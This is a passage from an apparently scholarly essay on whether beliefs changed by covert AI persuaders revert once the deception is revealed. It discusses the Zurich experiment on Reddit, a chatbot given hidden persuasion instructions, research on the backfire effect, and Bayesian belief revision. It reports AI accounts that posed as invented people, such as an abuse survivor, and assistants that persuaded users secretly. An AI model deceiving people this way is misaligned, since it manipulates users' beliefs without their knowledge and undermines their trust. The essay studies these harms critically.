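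Researchers have measured how long beliefs changed by AI persuaders last without a reveal, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured belief immediately after their debriefing. No published experiment with AI persuaders seems to have measured belief again weeks after a reveal, or to have waited a day or a month before the reveal. The older sleeper experiments didn't test a delayed reveal either, because people learned about the source in the same session as the message. Shen and colleagues, who gave chatbots hidden aims, did not test whether the changes lasted beyond the session, and they name this as a gap.

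Researchers could test the predictions by randomly assigning people to learn the truth at once, after a day, after a month or only at the end of the study. A month after each reveal, they would ask about the belief in a seemingly unrelated survey, as the phone interviewers did in 1988, and ask the same questions of people who had not yet learned the truth. Half of each group would first answer a question about the chatbot that did not repeat what the reveal had said. If this question lowered support only among people who already knew the truth, those people had remembered what the chatbot was but had stopped connecting it with their opinion. Some people would stay deceived for two months, so the researchers would have to choose a topic on which a temporary false impression could do little harm.

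## Anger, distrust and hardening after the reveal

Ines may stay angry with the company behind the stranger for years, whether or not she still supports the charge. Her anger would not show that she had returned to her old view. The best-known late reveal outside a laboratory, on Reddit in 2025, produced plenty of evidence of anger but none about whether persuaded people went back to their old views.

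### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the forum r/ChangeMyView, which had almost four million members, people post an opinion for others to argue against. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there and counted the deltas those accounts won. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not ask the moderators for permission.

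*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a language model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for inferring personal details, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

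Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those in the forum's own style 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for replies by ordinary users. The comparison favours the AI because it sets the best of 16 drafts against all of the users' direct replies, including careless ones. The researchers also excluded posts that had since disappeared, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478, and people who delete their posts may differ from people who award deltas.

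#### Invented lives

Some of the accounts made up personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces comments in which they posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience and 75 per cent to outside sources such as laws or research reports, so at least 39 per cent did both.

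These figures show roughly how much of an argument could be discredited by revealing that the persuader was an AI. The reveal could discredit the personal experience, but not the laws and studies, provided they existed. Most people who reread the argument would have found at least part of it still valid.

#### How users found out

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Someone persuaded in November therefore went about five months before learning the truth. According to the draft, no user had ever suggested that an AI wrote the comments, although shadow bans had hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks. The news probably surprised most people, which makes this case closer to Ines's than almost any laboratory experiment is.

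The moderators' announcement listed the accounts, so users could check whether they had argued with one. But it was a forum post, so people who had stopped visiting could easily miss it. A bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *Point of view* said researchers who study people without their consent must inform them as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

The announcement also told users, all at once, that the commenters were machines, that their purpose was to test persuasion, and that their life stories were false. The moderators who announced this described the experiment as "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Even if someone had measured users' beliefs afterwards, it would have been hard to tell which piece of news had changed them.

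#### Who was angry, and with whom

The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. One of them, Logan MacGregor, told the Washington Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated. He had joined the forum because it seemed a "safe human place" to exchange ideas (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). He also thought the researchers meant well and were right about the challenge AI poses.

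Users wrote about 1,500 comments under the announcement. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) mentions that some of them discussed trust. People who comment on such a post are probably angrier than those who only read it. Retraction Watch's own readers disagreed. One wrote that if AI comments became common, they would become "unpersuadable", because they change their mind online only when they feel they are talking to a person. Another asked why the author mattered if the words had worked. Neither said that an AI account had persuaded them, so their comments show how people reason about such a reveal rather than how it affects a changed belief.

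Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

The university at first told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights, the risks were minimal, and suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning and that the committee planned stricter reviews. The researchers defended the secrecy as necessary. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that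 they later apologised, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data.

Nearly all the recorded anger was about consent and deception, and it was directed at the researchers and their university rather than the language models. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. If they don't, they will distrust human commenters because of what the AI accounts did.

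Exposed deception doesn't always make people angry. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* describes a small study in which researchers hid that they were testing whether participants would react to signs of a coming sexual assault. When the participants learned the truth, none reported distress, and one said the study had been fun. But they had volunteered for research, and they may have found it hard to criticise the interviewer to her face.

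#### Did anyone change back?

No study appears to have asked the people who read the accounts' comments whether they changed their minds back after the announcement. Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the accounts wrote, not its effect on readers. The experiment measured persuasion only by deltas, which people can award for a small concession as well as a complete change of mind. It took no baseline rating of users' views, so even a follow-up survey could not have shown what share of them reversed.

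The moderators could feasibly have asked the users who awarded deltas to the AI comments whether they still held their changed views. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, so there were at most 137 people to ask. Because changed views can fade with time anyway, the moderators could have compared these users with others who had awarded deltas to human commenters in the same months, though the two groups would also have read different arguments.

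### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Unlike the Reddit users, the participants in the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues had agreed to take part in a study, and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how people respond to a persuader they have begun to suspect than to how they respond to a betrayal.

The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with confidential instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was told to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary assistant,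 and 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion had a smaller effect partly because natural openings to bring up basic income were rare. The assistant never mentioned it to four in ten people in that group.

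Nobody told the participants about the hidden instructions, but at the end those in the stealth group agreed somewhat more than the control group that the assistant had been trying to persuade them (by 0.128 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.120). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by a similar amount. These differences amount to little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and each only just remained significant after correction for the number of questions. Participants reported these impressions in answer to survey questions, and some may not have thought about bias until they read the question.

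The suspicion did not visibly affect how much people used the assistant. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

The open conversation is better evidence on whether resentment protects people from persuasion. Participants rated the chatbot in that conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than others rated a chatbot that discussed autumn. They still moved a long way towards the persuasive chatbot's position. Evidently, people can change their minds within a few minutes even as they notice the persuasion and think less of the persuader.

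Velez and colleagues do not describe a debriefing or any reactions to one, and they cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small. The open-conversation group would have been ideal for a late reveal, since its attitudes had moved far enough to measure what share of the change the reveal reversed. The researchers could have told half of this group that the chatbot had instructions to oppose whatever view they started with, and would have argued the opposite to someone who disagreed with them. This would have suggested that the chatbot's choice of side was no evidence of which side is right. It resembles the debriefing in the firefighter experiments, in which students learned that others had read the reverse evidence.

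Distrust of one AI can spread to others, but it seems to weaken as it spreads. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, trust in AI assistants in general fell after the debriefing. DiGiuseppe and Robison found something similar when they warned people that ChatGPT might be biased against their party. An earlier version of their study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), reports that the stronger warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. Willingness to let AI challenge one's opinions again fell by 0.20, and trust in AI chatbots as a source of information fell by 0.10. Support for politicians using AI to research policy also fell, by 0.24, so the suspicion extended to a use of AI unrelated to people's own conversations.

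### What reactance predicts

The psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance holds that when people feel someone is threatening a freedom they thought they had, they become motivated to restore it. A customer under pressure to buy the red car may suddenly prefer the blue one. The freedom can also be the freedom to make up one's own mind. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found in 2005, in experiments on messages about flossing and drinking, that reactance is best described as a blend of anger and critical thoughts about the message.

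When Ines learns that a company secretly steered her, she may well feel that it interfered with her freedom to decide. She could restore her sense of freedom by rejecting the company's conclusion. Her belief would then revert to what it was before, or overshoot if she wants to prove her independence. She could also keep her new belief and write the company a furious letter, because hostility towards whoever threatened her freedom is another way to restore her sense of it.

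If the moderators tell her that a machine has fooled her and that she should reconsider, she may feel that they are now the ones telling her what to think. Reactance against them would lead her to keep the new view or defend it more strongly. Reactance theory therefore gives fairly strong grounds to expect anger, but we can use it to predict what happens to the belief only if we know whose pressure she resents.

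Researchers could vary the wording of the reveal to test whether reactance against the messenger causes hardening. One group would be told to disregard what the chatbot said, and another that they could decide for themselves what to make of it. If reactance is the cause, hardening should appear mainly in the first group. The second wording has some support from research on requests, in which people agree more often when the person asking adds that they are free to refuse.

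Most research on reactance concerns messages that are pushy from the start. A hidden attempt at persuasion that comes to light later may feel different, because the pressure is already over. Studies of AI persuaders provide little evidence that anger drives changes in belief. In the British experiment, the card that disclosed the chatbot's aim made people argue back more but didn't make them angrier. The overshoot after the conspiracy debriefing is more simply explained by the second conversation, which gave people new arguments. People on Reddit were angry, but nobody measured their beliefs.

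### The backfire effect and its disappearance

The idea that correcting a false belief can strengthen it became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published *When Corrections Fail* in 2010. In their experiment, students read a mock news article in which remarks by President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions also described an official report that had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, about a third of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with nearly two thirds of those who read one. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

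The evidence for the backfire effect was weak from the beginning. The result came from a few dozen conservative students. In a second experiment, a correction about Iraq did not backfire among conservatives in general, although one about Bush's tax cuts did. A correction about stem cell research, which the researchers thought liberals might resist, had no clear effect on them in either direction.

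Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrections on 52 issues, chosen because one political side had reason to resist the facts. None of the corrections backfired. On average, people moved towards the evidence, even when it embarrassed politicians they supported.

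Nyhan and Reifler accepted that the effect was rarer than they had thought, and joined Wood and Porter in testing corrections of claims that Donald Trump made in 2016. Trump's supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but hardly changed their opinion of him. The reverse happened in the advice experiment by Smith and colleagues, where opinions of the persuader clearly fell. People may therefore change a belief without blaming its source, or blame the source without changing the belief. How they felt about the source beforehand probably makes a difference, since Trump's supporters were strongly attached to him and few people are attached to a chatbot they have only just started using.

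Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also tested for backlash in three large experiments, giving people evidence against their views on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. They found none, even in the groups where they most expected it. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer concluded in a 2020 review that backfire effects are not robust, and that unreliable questions may explain some of them. In a 2021 review, Nyhan argued that misperceptions last mainly because the benefits of corrections fade and people keep hearing the false claims from politicians they trust.

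Nearly all of these corrections concerned beliefs that people had held for years, often as part of a political identity. If such beliefs rarely harden, a belief that Ines acquired last week should be even less likely to harden. The comparison is imperfect because the corrections addressed claims and did not expose a deception.

These experiments also measured only further movement in the wrong direction, not whether people became more resistant to later arguments. There is almost no evidence about that kind of hardening with AI persuaders.

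### Reasons to defend a belief one was tricked into

Even if hardening is rare, people may have motives for keeping their changed beliefs, such as the wish to be consistent. In 1978, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to join an experiment that started at 7 a.m. When students learned the time at the outset, 31 per cent agreed and 24 per cent turned up. When the researchers withheld the time until students had said yes, 56 per cent still agreed and 53 per cent turned up. Learning the full facts after agreeing had much less effect than learning them beforehand.

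Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found in 1981 that the technique worked mainly because people felt an obligation to the person who had asked. If someone else made the second request, the effect largely disappeared. Learning late that the persuader was a chatbot should remove most of that obligation, since few people would feel they owed anything to a company's software. Ines might still stick with her view because she wants to be consistent with herself, but this kind of experiment offers less support for that.

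A public commitment may matter more. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard showed in 1955 that people who had written down and signed their judgements of the length of lines gave in to a mistaken group less often than people who had not. Members of r/ChangeMyView who award a delta announce in public that they have changed their view, and the forum asks them to explain why. They therefore have a commitment and also reasons in their own words, and such reasons helped beliefs survive in the firefighter experiments. But after the reveal, the delta also became a public record of losing an argument to a machine, which some members may have wanted to disown.

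In a 2007 review, Kathleen Vohs, Roy Baumeister and Jason Chin argued that people who feel duped are angry with the other person and also with themselves, because they cooperated. To avoid blaming themselves or looking gullible, people can drop the belief quickly and loudly, or they can deny that the persuader had any influence. In surveys, many people known to have lost money to fraud do not mention it when asked. This suggests that denial is common, although they may simply be hiding the loss from the interviewer.

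Denial is easier because people remember their old opinions badly. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high-school students discuss busing pupils to integrate schools, in groups where one well-prepared member worked for the researchers. Afterwards, students whose views had changed remembered their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. If Ines now believes that she was always fairly open to the charge, she will think that the stranger changed her opinion very little and that she has nothing to take back. She can then be angry about the lie and keep her rating at 60 without feeling any contradiction.

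No experiment seems to have tested these motives after revealing that a persuader was an AI. In a simple test, researchers could truthfully tell some people that most others had also moved towards the chatbot's position, which should make their own change less embarrassing. If these people then reverted more than those told only that the persuader was an AI, embarrassment would have been keeping the others from reverting. Before the reveal, researchers could also ask everyone to recall their original position, to see how many still knew that they had changed.

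### When the machine offered comfort

After a reveal, how supported people feel should fall more than their belief in an argument. The evidence in an argument, such as a traffic figure, is equally accurate whoever typed it. But a sentence like "I know how hard this is" comforts people largely because they think someone knows and cares, so it loses much of its value when they learn that a machine wrote it.

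Experiments with labels support this. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people, but labeling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, and only the labels differed. When people thought a human had written the replies, they found them more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. The gap was mainly due to replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a "human" reply also felt less supported. By contrast, an AI label made almost no difference with the policy arguments that Gallegos and colleagues tested.

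These labels came with the reply, so they don't show how a later reveal affects comfort that someone has already felt. The nearest real case is Koko, a peer-support service. Its co-founder Rob Morris said in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3. Users had rated these messages more highly than ones people wrote alone, but Morris said the approach stopped working once users learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt empty. He published no figures on the size of the change.

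Distrust could also spread to messages that people wrote themselves. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), who tried an AI writing aid for online mental health support, worried that people who knew such tools existed would start to doubt every comment. One expected posters to wonder whether anyone had actually read their post. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but Gilbert had the same worry about r/ChangeMyView.

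Some of the Reddit accounts offered comfort as well as arguments. A man who had felt less alone after reading the survivor's comment learned in April 2025 that the survivor was invented. He could still agree with the comment's view of how courts treat such cases, which didn't depend on the survivor being real. The university judged the risk of trauma minimal, but there is no sign that anyone asked readers like him.

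Some of the benefit can survive the reveal. A person who slept better after a kind message still benefited from the sleep, and a practical suggestion that worked will still work. A study could measure this by asking people, before and after they learn that an AI wrote the reply, to rate separately how cared for they felt and how useful the reply was. Ratings of care should fall much further than ratings of usefulness. If the stranger told Ines that he dreaded his mornings too, she might still accept his traffic figures after the reveal but no longer feel that another commuter had understood her.

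## Whether a reasonable person should change back

Whether Ines should still accept the traffic figures depends on what evidence she has left. The students in the firefighter experiments had none, because Anderson and colleagues had made it all up. Ines may still have some, so either keeping or dropping her new belief could be a mistake.

This standard applies only to the factual part of her view. Her support for the charge depends partly on whether she thinks it would reduce traffic, and also on how much she minds paying and how much she cares about people who take the bus. If the stranger made her care more about bus passengers, learning that it was a chatbot doesn't show that she now cares too much.

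### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

If Ines believes the stranger's claim that a charge shortened their commute, she is relying on testimony, that is, on the stranger's word. But when she works out that fewer cars would make her bus faster, she is relying on an argument she can check herself. According to *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in the online reasoning guide Fallacy Files, a liar's testimony deserves little weight, but an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether the person making it is a liar.

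Most real arguments contain some testimony. The stranger might have argued that traffic fell in another city, that Ines's city is similar, and that traffic would therefore fall in hers too. She can judge whether the conclusion follows, but until she looks up the other city, she has only the stranger's word about it. Once she finds the traffic figures in that city's own records, it no longer matters who first mentioned them.

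Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to take someone's word. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* contrasts a liberal view, on which having no reason for doubt can be enough, with a conservative view, on which the listener also needs positive reasons to think the claim true. The dispute matters less after the reveal, because Ines now knows that the stranger lied about having a commute. On either view, she should stop relying on its word alone.

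### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock used the term "defeater" for anything that takes away the force of a reason. In *Justification and Defeat*, he defined a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

Suppose a vase looks red, and you conclude it is red. If its maker tells you it is white, you have a rebutting defeater. If you notice a red lamp shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. The vase may still be red, but its appearance is now weak evidence of its color.

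Learning that a persuader was an AI, had a sponsor or made up its figures can give people grounds to discount the reasons it gave, but isn't by itself evidence against its conclusion. Traffic may have fallen in other cities even if the chatbot invented the numbers. If people have grounds to discount every reason they had for changing their minds, they are justified in returning to their original view. They need a reason against the conclusion to justify moving even further from it than they were at the start.

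A defeater can also reduce the support that a reason gives without removing it, as McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat*. Ines might learn that the stranger's sponsor makes toll cameras and still have some reason to trust the sponsor's figures, for instance if it would face a penalty for publishing false ones.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

Judging a belief merely by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives an example. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry quickly brought up this history, although it had no bearing on whether smoke is harmful.

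But a belief's origin can be evidence of whether it is true. Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief is probably true if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight. It is harder to show that a belief is false because it has a bad origin. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. A belief that came from the toy is unjustified, but random answers are right about half the time, so its origin is no evidence that it is false. A bad origin is evidence of falsehood only if the process is wrong more often than right, which Klement thinks is rare.

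Ines would therefore commit the fallacy if she concluded from the stranger being a chatbot that the charge will not work, but not if she concluded only that she has lost one of her reasons for thinking it will.

If a chatbot is instructed to oppose whatever each person believes, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, its choice of side gives no one a reason to move past their baseline, because they learn nothing new from it. Such a chatbot might seem to be one of Klement's rare cases, because it will be wrong more often than not if people are right more often than not.

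Dismissing a good argument because of its source is also a mistake. Simion holds in *Resistance to Evidence* that people ought to update their beliefs on available evidence that nothing has defeated. Ballantyne (2015) warns in *Debunking biased thinkers (including ourselves)* that dismissing people who disagree with us as biased is often less reasonable than it seems, partly because of how people judge bias. Ines should be especially careful if thinking "it was only a chatbot" lets her return to the view she preferred.

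### Harman's case for keeping the belief

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended keeping a belief after losing track of the reasons for it. Few people remember where they learned that India has more people than the United States. Under what Harman called the foundations theory, people must keep track of their original reasons and drop any belief that lacks an adequate one, so they would have to give up most of what they believe. Harman thought people should not even try to remember all their reasons, because doing so would clutter their minds.

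Harman preferred what he called the coherence theory, which says that people may keep a belief "in the absence of a special reason not to" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*). According to Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Harman took the debriefing experiments as evidence that people do not keep track of which beliefs support which, and so can't tell when new evidence undermines the basis of an old belief.

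This could excuse some of the Reddit users. Someone who learned the truth months after changing her mind may have heard other arguments since, and may not know which of them now supports her view.

Critics doubt that merely having a belief is ever a reason to keep it. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him recently, which gave him a new justification. He thought a belief that it would be sunny next Sunday would be unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor similar background knowledge. David Christensen similarly argued that a person who simply decides that an unseen coin came up tails has no justification for continuing to think so.

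Ines's background knowledge counts against her new view. She knows it came from an evening with someone who lied to her, so she can't assume it probably had a good source.

Harman's theory may not even excuse the students in the debriefing experiments. According to Feldman, it requires people to give up a belief when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that a debriefing puts people in this position, so keeping the belief is irrational by Harman's own theory. A defender could reply that the students knew the case studies were worthless but did not realise that their belief still depended on them, which is more plausible after five months than after five minutes.

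*Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram, 1991) examines arguments that one method of revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. These arguments are weak because an easier method may save effort without leading people to the truth. The effort of keeping track of reasons also varies. In 1979, Doyle wrote a computer program that recorded the reasons for each of its conclusions and withdrew a conclusion when no valid reason remained. People can't do this in their heads, but an online conversation usually leaves a transcript. Ines can reread the thread and see which of her reasons came from the stranger, so the effort of keeping track is a weak excuse for her.

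### How far back she should go

Probability theory can show how much of a belief should remain. The simplest method uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

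Ines at first thinks there is a 0.40 probability that road charges generally reduce traffic, so her odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. The stranger tells her about a city where traffic fell after a charge, and she looks it up and confirms it. Suppose traffic falls in 80 per cent of cities with a charge if charges generally work, and in 40 per cent, for other reasons, if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2.

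The stranger also tells her that it has studied the question and is convinced that charges work. She thinks an honest commuter would be twice as likely to reach this conclusion if charges worked than if they didn't, so she gives this statement a likelihood ratio of 2 as well. Her odds become 0.67 × 2 × 2, or about 2.67, which is a probability of 0.73.

Now she learns that the stranger was a chatbot promoting the charge for a toll-camera company. It would have claimed to be convinced whether or not charges worked, so the likelihood ratio of that claim falls to 1. If she still gives the fact about the city its full weight, her odds are 0.67 × 2, or 1.33, and her belief should fall to 0.57. The reversal share is 0.48, so she should undo about half of her original change in belief.

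Learning that the persuader was an AI could also reasonably strengthen a belief. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a forum post, gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer whose moves people trusted because they knew how it searched for them. If Ines thinks the chatbot is impartial and knows more about traffic than a commuter, she might raise the likelihood ratio she assigns to its testimony from 2 to 3, and her belief should then rise to 0.80. But she would need some reason to think it impartial, and its lie about the commute counts against that.

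These calculations assume that the chatbot's word and the fact about the city are separate pieces of evidence. If the stranger was convinced only because of that city, its word added nothing once Ines knew the fact. She should have stopped at 0.57 during the conversation, and the reveal only gives her a chance to correct the error.

The reasonable reversal share also depends on the baseline. Someone who started at 0.10 and saw the same evidence would rise to 0.31 and should fall back to 0.18, a share of 0.61. Someone who started at 0.80 would rise to 0.94 and should fall back to 0.89, a share of 0.37. A doubter who reverses a larger share than a believer after the same reveal may therefore be no more suspicious of AI, since both could be updating their beliefs by the same rule.

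### A persuader who shows only favourable facts

Ines checked the fact about the city and it is true, but it may deserve less weight than we have given it so far, because she did not choose the city. If the company wanted her to support the charge, its chatbot would have looked for a city where traffic fell and ignored the others.

Suppose five cities have tried a charge, and the chatbot would mention any one of them where traffic fell. A person who hears its example then learns only that traffic fell in at least one of the five, not that it fell in a typical city. If charges work, the probability of this is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997. If they don't, it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.92. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, so the example is almost no evidence that charges work, even though it is true. With two cities instead of five, the ratio would be 1.5.

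If the chatbot's word also has no evidential weight, Ines's confidence should fall to 0.42, almost her baseline. She can do better by looking up the other four cities herself. If traffic fell in three of the five, the full record has a likelihood ratio of about 0.89 and her confidence should end at 0.37. She would then have a slight rebutting reason, and a small overshoot below her baseline would be correct. If traffic fell in four, her confidence should end at 0.78, higher than the chatbot had raised it.

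In the table, she has always started at 0.40 and reached 0.73 in the conversation.

| What Ines learns or concludes | Ratio for the facts | Ratio for the chatbot's word | Reasonable belief | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is more reliable than a commuter | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| It would say the same whether or not charges worked | 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| It also picked the one city from five | 1.08 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
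| Traffic fell in three of the five cities | 0.89 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.09 |
| It invented the city (she had not checked) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The example shows why an intent disclosure can weaken even true evidence. The disclosure reveals how somebody chose the facts, and the same facts can support different conclusions if they were chosen differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments in which people generalised more from examples when they thought a helpful teacher had chosen them than when they thought the choice was random. An identity disclosure doesn't reveal how the facts were chosen. A chatbot may have reported the first city it found, and a human campaigner may have searched for a week for a favourable one. The difference between the intent card and the AI label in the British experiment fits this reasoning.

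The persuader's identity and purpose can also matter in combination. An ordinary commuter may know about one or two other cities, but a chatbot can search all of them for examples that suit its case. Once Ines knows that the persuader wanted to mislead her, the fact that it was an AI gives her more reason to discount what it showed her.

A persuader can select arguments as well as facts, as the system on Reddit did when it posted only the best of its drafts. If a persuader can produce a convincing case for either side, finding its case convincing is weak evidence that it is right. This problem does not apply to a short proof that someone can check completely, but few arguments about public policy can be checked that way.

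People don't discount slanted sources as much as they should. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal Perez and Dolan (2025) had 200 people learn which of two options paid better from sources that were favourable, unfavourable or unbiased. Participants could identify the biases but only partly corrected for them. If the same happens when people learn of a persuader's intent, some of the belief that persists will be unwarranted.

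### Whether continued influence can be rational

Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that the continued influence effect, which psychologists have usually treated as an error, can be the right response to contradictory sources. A person who hears a claim and then a retraction doesn't know for certain which is correct, so it can be reasonable to settle on a belief somewhere between the two.

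Suppose a person's belief in a claim is 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3. Hearing the claim from a good source triples the odds, which raises belief to 0.67. A retraction from a weaker source then halves the odds, which lowers belief to 0.50. A person who stays at 0.50 instead of returning to 0.40 has understood the retraction and given it appropriate weight. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) likewise treats continued influence as rational when the source of the retraction is less credible than the source of the claim.

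The argument by Desai and colleagues also depends on the order of the reports. Someone who retracts a claim already knows about it, so the two reports are not independent. In an earlier paper, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2019), Madsen, Desai and Pilditch built this dependence into a model. They asked 101 people how reliable various sources were, and how likely reliable and unreliable sources would be to make an erroneous report. They put the answers into a Bayesian network, which calculates how evidence about one uncertain fact should change the probability of others linked to it. According to the model, belief in the claim should stay above its starting level after the retraction, while trust in the sources should fall.

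Participants' answers matched the model only in part. The retracted claim continued to influence their answers to the usual questions about the story. But when the researchers asked directly for the probability that the claim was true, the answers fell below the starting level and were lower than the model justified. The researchers had estimated that starting level by working backwards from another group's answers, so the comparison is not very reliable. In the 2020 paper, Desai and colleagues report that many individuals accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few could carry out the full update.

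The model also takes people's assumptions as given. It can show that a belief is consistent with someone's views about the sources, but not that the person has good reason for those views. Ecker and Antonio's experiment showed that distrust of the retraction can't explain every case.

Another objection comes from *Disinformation elicits learning biases*. In its main experiment, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines and learned the results from agents that sometimes lied. One agent told the truth half the time, so its reports were no better than random (a likelihood ratio of 1). Participants knew how often it told the truth, yet they still learned from it. Nobody had told them that this made its reports useless, so some may not have realised it. Still, the result suggests that people can give weight to a source that they have enough information to ignore.

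Other evidence makes ordinary people's reasoning look better. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, had 200 Americans read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, then that another prosecutor had denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, then returned to the baseline, or close enough that the difference could be chance. This happened whether or not the politician belonged to the reader's party. On the whole, people updated roughly as a Bayesian model predicted, though more cautiously.

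Ines may also reasonably doubt the moderators' announcement. If she is 80 per cent sure that the stranger was the company's chatbot, and the facts keep their full weight, her belief should be 0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.60.

Ines needs a different test for her own reasoning. The firefighter students could explain whichever conclusion their evidence suggested, and if people would have found an explanation for either conclusion, finding one is no evidence that the conclusion is right. Ines can ask herself whether she would have thought of an equally good reason against the charge if the stranger had argued against it. If so, the thought about her bus should count for less, even though she came up with it herself.

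### Deception as a wrong in itself

Ines may feel that this arithmetic overlooks her main complaint, which is that the company lied to her. That complaint doesn't depend on what she should now believe. Even if every figure was accurate and the charge would work, the company posed as a fellow commuter and so took away her chance to decide how far to trust a maker of toll cameras. She can hold this against the company and still keep her new belief.

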